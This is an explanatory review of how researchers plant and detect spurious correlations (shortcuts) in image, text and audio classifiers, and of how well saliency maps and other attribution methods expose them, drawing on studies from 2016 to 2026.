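# Finding and fixing spurious correlations as a test of model explanations

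## What is a spurious correlation, and how could an explanation expose one?

An image or text classifier is a program that learns to assign labels from examples that people have labeled. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs match those labels, but does not specify which parts of an input should matter. If most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, the water predicts the label, and the trained classifier may depend on the water more than on the bird. Researchers call a correlation like this spurious because it holds in the data but is not what the task is about.

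Model explanations are methods that show what a trained model's output depends on. People can use them to catch classifiers that depend on the wrong thing. This also tests the explanations themselves, since a correct explanation ought to reveal the fault, and a person who acts on it ought to get a better classifier. Most of the founding experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used image and text classifiers.

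### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Radiology technicians place a metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens can differ between hospitals. If one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, the token predicts the diagnosis. The token is then a *spurious feature*, an input property that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious feature.

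*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) points out that which features are spurious depends on the task. The water behind the bird, for example, is relevant for classifying habitats. Waterbirds do spend their time on water, so that correlation exists in the world, whereas the token predicts pneumonia only because of how someone assembled the data.

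Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how differences between hospitals affect a classifier. They trained a neural network on pooled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% of images had a pneumonia label, and from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a separate hospital network in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test, so a model could get much of the higher score without detecting any disease.

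To test the cause more directly, the researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases while holding the total constant. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are rough because they rest on just 39 pneumonia cases, but since only the prevalence at each hospital changed, the gap is hard to explain by anything except the shortcut. The Indiana images served as a *shifted test set*, meaning test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label as it did in training.

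### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the fault

Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. That part contains the same tokens in the same proportions, so the shortcut works there as well as it did in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all give the right answer on such images, so testing on more of them can't reveal which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had learned position.

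Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, note that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. As a result, the worse of two models can have the higher test accuracy. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared two versions of a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first version could use words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. For the second, the researchers had removed many such words by hand. The first version was more accurate on the ordinary test split (94.0% versus 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages that the researchers collected separately (57.3% versus 69.0%).

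Testing a model on outside data exposes a shortcut only if the spurious correlation is absent from that data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 lost half their performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from a shortcut, because patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both the training data and the outside data. A developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't be sure of choosing a test set without the correlation. An explanation might show the developer what the shortcut is.

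### What kinds of explanation there are

A *feature attribution* scores each part of an input by its importance to the output. A *saliency map* shows those scores as colors or brightness over an image.

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how much a tiny change in a pixel would change the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers.

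A gradient can be close to zero even for an important feature, if the score has already leveled off. Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by accumulating gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x. The score for feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

and the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the two ends. Several sets of axioms single out this formula, but as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes, each of them fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

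SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the features.

LIME treats the classifier as a black box. It divides an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, then hides random subsets of them and records the classifier's output each time. It fits a linear model with only a few nonzero weights to those outputs, counting variants more heavily the closer they are to the original, and presents the weights as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues, who devised LIME, note that it cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because no patch accounts for the label.

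Grad-CAM works further inside the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes it as taking the gradient of the class score with respect to the last convolutional layer, the last stage that still preserves the layout of the image. The result is a coarse map of regions.

Some explanations, such as TCAV, score concepts rather than parts of the input. The user collects example images of a concept, such as stripes, and finds the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes them from other images. The score measures how sensitive the network's output for a class is to movement in that direction. The user has to think of a concept before testing it.

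Influence methods rank training examples by their estimated effect on a prediction. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (Idahl, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier test in which researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training examples and used the ranking to help find the mislabeled ones.

Learned internal features come from a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, that breaks a network's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher works out what a pattern responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and can then switch the pattern off to see what changes.

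### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what the model's output depends on. It is *plausible* if it agrees with what a person thinks the model should rely on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused the two. They warned that an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case, for instance when a judge consults a model's prediction of reoffending.

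Adebayo and colleagues showed that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and redrew the saliency maps at each step. Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not. They still traced the outline of a bird after all the weights had been randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

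Later work narrowed the conclusion. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail the randomization test for reasons other than insensitivity to the model. So the original result shows that a map can still look convincing after the model it supposedly explains has been randomized, but not that Guided Backprop is always uninformative. No agreed test has replaced the original one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their results can vary across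 tasks and models.

When a model relies on a shortcut, an explanation cannot be both faithful and plausible. If a pneumonia classifier relies on the token, a faithful map highlights the token, which no radiologist would accept as a reason, while a plausible map highlights the lungs and hides the problem. An odd-looking map could also mean that either the model or the map is wrong, and changing the input can show which. DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps often highlighted the left and right markers on the X-rays, so they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

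### The wolf and the horse

Two demonstrations made the idea popular. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose. LIME's explanation of a misclassified husky showed the snow. The researchers used such explanations to test whether graduate students would notice the problem.

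The snow is an early example of a *planted shortcut*, a spurious feature that experimenters add to the training data (here by choosing the photographs) so that they know what the model relies on. That knowledge lets us say that LIME was right. But a classifier trained on 20 images with one obvious cue is about the easiest possible case.

The horse classifier learned its spurious correlation by accident. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They tested a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local image patterns statistically, and a deep neural network. The two scored nearly the same on horses, with 80.45% and 81.60% average precision respectively. The researchers then drew saliency maps with layer-wise relevance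 propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score backward through the model and divides it among the units in proportion to their contributions. The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector maps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag.

They then cut the tag out of the picture, and the Fisher vector model no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse. These edits, more than the maps, show that the model relied on the tag. It also used other cues, since many of the remaining horse photographs came from riding competitions, where it drew on hurdles and other surroundings.

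According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organizers and participants did not notice the tags for many years. A shortcut is *known* if someone has told the person using the explanation what to look for, and *unknown* otherwise. The copyright tag was unknown when the maps exposed it, which makes this case more impressive than the wolf example, but we can't tell from one success how often such a search would fail.

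The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was responding to cues in the questioner's posture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the lesson to a recent kind of explanation for language models. Researchers judge these explanations by how well they allow a reconstruction, but a successful reconstruction, like Hans's right answers, doesn't show how the result came about.

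### Three jobs for an explanation

In the horse case, the maps only *detected* the shortcut. An explanation can also *specify the repair*, by indicating what to change in the data or the model, and *check the repair* afterwards. Experiments differ in which of these they measure. Idahl and colleagues list four common designs. In two of them, users identify a model's fault or pick the better of two models, which requires only detection. In the other two, users improve a model or uncover bad training examples, and the experimenters can measure performance again after the repair.

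An explanation that does one job well may not do the others. Zech and colleagues drew heat maps that highlighted the metal token, but a pneumonia classifier could still use information about the hospital if every token were covered. The heat maps came from a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough for that network to do so with at least 95% certainty.

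A common way to fix a spurious correlation starts with a *mask*, a human annotation of which parts of an input are relevant or irrelevant to the label. The developer then retrains the model with an *explanation penalty*, a term added to the training loss that grows when the model's explanation gives weight to parts marked irrelevant. A clean saliency map is then weak evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut, because the penalty trained the model to produce clean maps. The model may still use the shortcut without the map showing it.

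Better results do not prove the explanation faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust and perform better, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Finding a shortcut is harder to fake, since random highlights would seldom single out "Posting". To test a repair, the experimenter can use a *random-explanation control*, repeating the repair with random or irrelevant explanations and measuring how much of the gain remains.

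## How do researchers plant a shortcut and check that the model uses it?

Researchers can use a planted shortcut to test an explanation only if the model has learned the shortcut, and models don't learn every correlation in their training data. So after adding the spurious feature and training a model on the altered data, researchers confirm from the model's behavior that it relies on the feature before they look at the explanations.

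### Contaminating the training data

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) give a detailed version of the procedure for images. They used hand X-rays to predict the stage of bone development, knee X-rays to predict the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They chose three signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. Each signal occupies a definite part of the image, so the researchers could specify in advance the map a faithful explanation should produce.

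The researchers attached each signal to a single class. A *contamination function* takes an image, its label and a signal, and returns the altered image. For the hand X-rays, it could paste the tag onto every image in the "pre-puberty" class and leave the other four classes alone. The researchers then trained a network normally on the altered images. The training loss did not include any term for the tag, so the network learned to use the tag only because the tag predicted the label. They compared these contaminated models with clean models that did not depend on any of the three signals, and trained five of each kind from different random starting points.

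To measure reliance, they defined a *spurious score*. It uses only images that lack the signal and that the model does not already assign to the target class, since the others could not switch to it:

score = P( prediction with signal added = target class | prediction without signal ≠ target class )

Suppose an experimenter has 200 untagged X-rays, none of which the model classifies as pre-puberty. The experimenter pastes the tag onto all of them, and the model now classifies 180 as pre-puberty, for a score of 180/200 = 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. This model would count as spurious. A model that scored 0.5 would fit neither definition, so the experiment compares only clear cases.

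The score doesn't involve any explanation, so researchers can use it to check explanations. However, it shows only that the tag is enough to change the prediction. The model also has to classify untagged images, so it must have learned other features, and it may still give them some weight when the tag is present.

The last step is to score the explanations. The researchers scored saliency maps by their visual similarity to a reference map that gives all the importance to the signal. The maps scored fairly well on the tag and poorly on the blur, at least when the experimenter knew which signal to look for.

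### Forcing the model to use the signal

A reference map of this kind can be wrong if the original features still predict the label. In the shortcut planted in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, and one of the paper's reference maps gave all the importance to the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on that dataset in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) and found that it could classify accurately from the background alone, the animal alone, or both. A map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been correct, but the test would have marked it as a failure.

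Zhou and colleagues avoid this by making the original features less informative. In a two-class problem, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the planted signal according to the new labels. A model that ignores the signal has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.7, a model can't be expected to exceed 70% without the signal, so one that reaches 95% must be using it. If r is 0.5, the original image carries no information about the label, so a nearly perfect model must rely almost entirely on the signal.

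The researchers also had to decide what a correct explanation should highlight when the signal is missing. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, a model can classify an image as negative because its corner is empty. A correct explanation should then highlight the corner in both classes.

For their main test, they trained 100 networks on pairs of easily confused bird species, with r set to 0.5. The signals were a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, and changes in brightness or hue. They analyzed the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy and computed the share of each map's total importance that fell inside the altered region. This share should have been close to 100%, but no method achieved that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have scored 40%. The maps often marked a watermark that was present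 better than one whose absence had decided the prediction.

The same approach works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They tested attention weights, which some text networks use to combine information from different words. People often read these weights as importance scores. The network reached over 97% accuracy, so it had to be using the articles, but only 8.6% of its attention fell on them, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

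Rationale models, which select some words and then classify from those words alone, nearly always picked out the articles in this test. But when half of each review contained articles unrelated to the label, the models sometimes selected those and missed informative ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before explaining a real model, by training a model that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checking whether the chosen method highlights it.

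### Planting nonsense words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, designed a protocol for text classifiers that uses made-up words. Since the words do not occur in the original data, they have no prior connection to any label. The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one made-up word determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the word determines the label only if a second made-up word is also present.
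- **Ordered pair:** two made-up words determine the label by the order in which they appear.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), a blog post about the same work, gives an example of an ordered pair. The review "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea". With "zeroa" alone, the review keeps its original positive label. Examples with only one of the words stop the model from treating either word as a cue by itself.

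Bastings and colleagues added such examples to three datasets, SST2 (short sentences from movie reviews), IMDB (reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic), making each 20% larger. For each combination of dataset and shortcut, they trained two kinds of network, an LSTM, which reads text sequentially, and BERT, a pretrained transformer. They then tested the networks on new examples that all contained the shortcut. Every network trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%. Networks trained on the original data scored 50%, which shows that nothing else in those examples predicted the label.

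They compared four families of attribution method in many configurations. Their main measure was precision, the share of the planted words that a method ranked at the top (in first place for a single token, in the first two for a pair). These are some of the results on SST2:

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
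| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients (zero baseline) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME (3,000 variants) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

On the ordered pair, the plain gradient was the best of these methods for BERT and the worst for the LSTM, and the reverse was true of gradient × input. Success on a single token also did not carry over to harder shortcuts. On IMDB, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 for the LSTM when the shortcut was a single token, but 0.35 when it was a token in context.

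Small choices within a method mattered as much. A gradient gives each word a list of numbers, which must be reduced to one score. Using the L2 norm (the list's length as a vector) gave BERT's precision of 1.00 on the ordered pair, while using the average gave about 0.42. Changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zeros to BERT's mask token raised that method's precision on the ordered pair from 0.31 to 0.71. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but a gap as large as the one between 0.31 and 1.00 is less likely to be.

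### Why the experiment needs a clean model

When an explanation method's map highlights a planted tag on a contaminated model, the experimenter has to test the method on the same tagged image with a model that does not use the tag. A tag usually has sharp edges and strong contrast, and a method that responds to those would highlight it on any model.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built an early version of this comparison. They pasted objects such as dogs into scenes such as bedrooms, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects lowered the first network's accuracy to chance and did not hurt the second's. On the same image, a good attribution method should therefore give the object much more importance for the first network than for the second, and a method that highlights dogs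 regardless of the network would fail.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, applied the idea to a watermark much like the one in the horse photographs. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each class had it, so it didn't help distinguish them. In the third, no training image had it. The networks from the first condition learned the shortcut, as their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

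The maps hardly reflected this. Under all three conditions, the five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the importance of an average part of the image. Without the watermark, the same area got about average importance. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on informative or uninformative watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. A plain edge-detection filter also highlighted the watermark.

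The networks trained without watermarks gave them the most importance of all, but this may not be an error. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had watermarks, so the watermarks affected their output somewhat. A clean model is a fair control only if the experimenter has checked its behavior too, which is the purpose of the 0.1 threshold in Adebayo and colleagues' design. Even with that check, their clean models produced maps that marked the tag. For input gradients on the dog photographs, the average similarity to the tag-only reference map was 0.76 for clean models and 0.71 for contaminated ones. The contaminated models' maps alone would have made the method appear to work.

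### Are planted shortcuts too easy?

Real shortcuts are rarely as simple as a tag that appears in only one class. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) tested how much this matters by generating small images containing a letter and two boxes and controlling the rule that set the label. When the rule depended on one object, most of the ten saliency methods they tested did reasonably well on average. When it depended on a combination, such as both boxes being present, no method's maps overlapped enough with the correct regions to meet the researchers' lenient standard. Natural backgrounds further lowered the worst-case results. Success on a single planted tag may therefore overstate how well a method would do in practice. Failure on one is stronger evidence, because there is little reason to trust a method to find subtle cues if it misses an obvious one.

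The choice of test can also change which method performs best. In *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, Serrano (2024) compared two gradient methods on language models with 7 billion parameters, using sentences in which certain earlier words must determine a later one. In the grammar test, the subject determines whether a verb is singular or plural. On Mistral, a user who checked the preceding tokens in the order of importance given by the better method would have to check 21% of them to reach a relevant one, compared with 45% in random order. In a second test, a book's title determines the name of its protagonist. There the same method did worse than random order, requiring the user to check 26% of the tokens rather than 15%.

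Serrano got the same recommendations from odd benchmark sentences as from more natural ones, so artificial wording did not cause the reversal. But the explanations in the grammar test covered the model's choice between two verb forms, while those in the fiction test covered its choice of a name out of everything it could have written. This difference may account for some of the reversal.

The main reply to these objections is that natural shortcuts come with no known answer to check an explanation against. Researchers can still make planted shortcuts more realistic. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to speech clips labeled "happy", which raised the AUC for that label from 0.761 to 0.943. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, instead selected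 recordings in which two sounds occurred together naturally, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one model on clips with the second sound and another on clips without it.

Four of the five pairs produced a shortcut. The model trained to recognize liquid sounds from clips with women's speech had a recall of 0.847 on similar clips and 0.579 on clips without the speech. The exception was the model trained to recognize dog sounds from clips with ticking clocks, which did about equally well with and without the clock (0.791 and 0.797). An experimenter who assumed that the correlation guaranteed a shortcut would have wrongly judged the explanation faulty for leaving out clocks.

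The recordings also contained sounds that the researchers had not controlled. For the clean applause model, the explanations pointed to crowd noise, and 21 of the 30 clips behind that finding had crowd-related labels. Bolaños and colleagues count this as a discovery, but they do not report whether the model did worse on applause clips without crowd labels.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to test whether a text model relies on a suspected natural cue. The test uses examples that contain the cue but don't have the label it usually goes with, and checks whether the model predicts that label more often than it does when the cue is absent. This can support a suspicion about one cue, but it doesn't show how many other shortcuts the model has learned, so nobody can calculate what share of them an explanation misses.

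## Do explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody is looking for?

Adebayo and colleagues open their 2022 paper with an engineer whom a hospital has given a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag, but nobody has told her. In many earlier demonstrations, the experimenter already suspected a spurious feature and checked whether the explanation highlighted it. The engineer doesn't suspect any particular feature, so she has to notice from the explanations themselves that something is wrong.

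The researchers concluded that the methods they tested could help confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspected, but could not reliably reveal an unknown one. Critics of explanation methods still cite this finding, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) includes it when summarizing their case. The evidence came from a study with 200 people and from computer comparisons of explanations. The comparisons support the conclusion less well than they first appear to.

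### Comparing contaminated and clean models

The computer comparison used the contaminated and clean models described earlier, with the spurious score confirming which was which. The researchers explained their predictions with four attribution methods: input gradients, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. To compare two saliency maps, they used the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two images look. They defined three measures:

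- The *known-signal measure* compares a contaminated model's map of a tagged image with the tag-only reference map. A high value is good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares a contaminated model's map of an untagged image with a clean model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because the faulty model's maps look like those of a sound one.
- The *false-alarm measure* compares the two models' maps of the same tagged image. A high value is bad, because the clean model appears to use the tag as well.

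The results for the hand X-rays were as follows:

| Method | Known signal, tag | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag | Known signal, blur | Cause for concern, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

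As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two unrelated natural photographs score below 0.005. Across all three datasets, no method scored above 0.35 on a known blur.

### Would the engineer notice?

The cause-for-concern measure is meant to represent the engineer's situation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps do not indicate an unknown tag or stripe, but the results for the tag fit this conclusion for only one of the four methods, Guided Backprop. For the other three, the values were between 0.32 and 0.42 across the hand, knee and dog images, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale. The contaminated models' maps therefore looked quite different from the clean models' maps, even on images without a tag. Guided Backprop's values were higher, at 0.64 to 0.75, but the randomization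 tests showed that its maps can stay much the same even when the network's weights change completely.

The low values also don't show that the engineer would notice a problem, because she has no clean model to compare hers with. A map can differ from the clean model's map and still look ordinary.

The difference might also have nothing to do with the tag. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can produce different maps, and Adebayo and colleagues do not report how similar two clean models' maps are. A cause-for-concern value of 0.37 would mean that the tag had no visible effect on the maps if that similarity were also about 0.37, but a large effect if it were 0.8.

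Other medical studies suggest that the missing baseline could be low. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared maps from glaucoma classifiers with the same architecture but trained on different parts of the data. For two of the four architectures, the median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* (2025) measured how much saliency maps of chest X-rays overlapped with regions that experts had marked. The overlap varied substantially between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Neither study used the structural similarity index, so their figures can't serve as the baseline, but they show why one is necessary.

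It is also unclear what a faithful map of an untagged image should show. The model can't be using a tag that isn't there, though it may be using the tag's absence. If it classifies the hand from the bones, a map that highlights only the bones is correct. The cause-for-concern measure therefore tests whether a shortcut affects the maps of images where the model may not be using it.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may still come across tagged images. Saliency maps exposed the copyright tag on the horse photographs because the researchers looked at photographs that had it. Adebayo and colleagues reply that the choice of image is the critical step, and that someone who doesn't know about the signal can't deliberately choose images that contain it. This is a serious problem if the signal is rare in her images, but if her hospital tags a large share of its X-rays, an ordinary sample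 will include some.

She could then get false alarms. The clean models' maps had a similarity of at least 0.41 to the tag-only reference map for every method and dataset, so she might find the tag and still not know whether the model used it.

### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV. For the hand X-rays, the concepts were six anatomical regions that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. When the researchers added the tag or the stripes as a concept, a statistical test distinguished the contaminated models from the clean ones, but it did not when they added the blur. When they compared only the scores for anatomical concepts, the test found no significant difference for any of the three signals, so a user who did not think to test the tag would have had no warning. However, TCAV did not wrongly indicate that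 clean models used the tag.

A method called ACE cuts images into segments and uses those as concepts, so people don't have to choose the concepts themselves. But the segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples the researchers tried, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Results from influence methods could mislead the engineer. A common check on their rankings is whether the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image. When the researchers explained a tagged image, more of the contaminated model's top-ranked images had tags, which would help someone looking for tags. But more of them also came from the correct class, since only one class had tags, so the faulty model would have done better on the check.

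### Training a detector to read the explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the similarity index with a measure that has a clear baseline. They trained a second model, here called the detector, to predict from an explanation whether it came from a contaminated or a clean classifier. The score is the detector's accuracy, and a score of 0.5 means the detector is only guessing and has found nothing useful in the explanations.

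The idea comes from information theory. The lowest loss any detector could achieve is 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 bits if the sets have identical distributions and 1 bit if they do not overlap. Since real detectors often had a higher loss than this, the researchers reported accuracy instead.

The researchers used two datasets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. As the spurious signal, they added a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 contaminated and 100 clean classifiers from different random starting weights. They trained the detector on explanations of 70 classifiers of each kind, then tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using new images. Because it had never seen those classifiers, it could not succeed by memorizing the quirks of individual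 networks. This design deals with the baseline problem in the cause-for-concern measure.

They tested Integrated Gradients, an influence method called TracInCP, and Concept Model Extraction, which reads concepts from a network's internal activity. The accuracies were:

| Dataset and signal | Integrated Gradients | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
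| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The detector often succeeded even on images that had no planted signal and belonged to a class the signal had never appeared with. On these images, its accuracy with Integrated Gradients maps was at least 0.98 on 3dshapes and between 0.59 and 0.69 on dSprites. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3dshapes maps that would have helped a person identify the faulty classifier, though this was their own inspection, not a user test.

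In these experiments, the explanations did contain information about the shortcut, even for images without it. But the detector had a great advantage over the engineer, because it had learned from 140 labeled classifiers, half of which relied on the same signal it had to detect. Anyone who could assemble such a collection would already know the shortcut. Training the detector on squares and testing it on stripes would be closer to the engineer's problem. The result shows that a better method of reading explanations might be possible, but it doesn't provide one that works on an unfamiliar shortcut.

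Cardozo and colleagues also criticized the similarity index. They made artificial heat maps from noise, which revealed nothing about the classifier, and ideal ones that highlighted the stripe whenever the classifier used it. The cause-for-concern measure was nearly the same for both, at 0.996 for the noise and 0.991 for the ideal maps, whereas the detector's accuracy was 0.51 for the noise and 0.82 for the ideal maps. However, Adebayo and colleagues had found that two images of random noise score below 0.00023 on the index. The index depends on the range of pixel values that the user assumes, so the two teams probably scaled their maps differently. The 0.996 therefore doesn't invalidate the earlier figures, but it shows that a similarity value means little without a baseline computed in the same way.

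### Two models with the same attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied the limits of what anyone can infer from certain attributions. Their theorem covers methods with two properties that Integrated Gradients and SHAP share.

A method is *complete* if the scores for all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input x and its average output over the baseline:

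φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

When the baseline is a single input, this is the sum already given for Integrated Gradients.

A method is *linear* if it scores the parts of a sum separately. When a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), feature j must get the same score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. The model itself doesn't have to be linear.

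A case with one feature shows the difficulty. Take the input x = 1, the baseline 0 and two models:

f(x) = x  and  g(x) = min(2x, 1)

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0) = 1 for the first model and g(1) − g(0) = 1 for the second. But the models behave differently near x = 1. If the feature falls from 1 to 0.8, f also falls to 0.8, while g stays at 1 because it is flat above 0.5. Conversely, the model h(x) = |2x − 1| outputs 1 at both 0 and 1, so its feature gets a score of zero, even though the output near x = 1 changes twice as fast as the feature.

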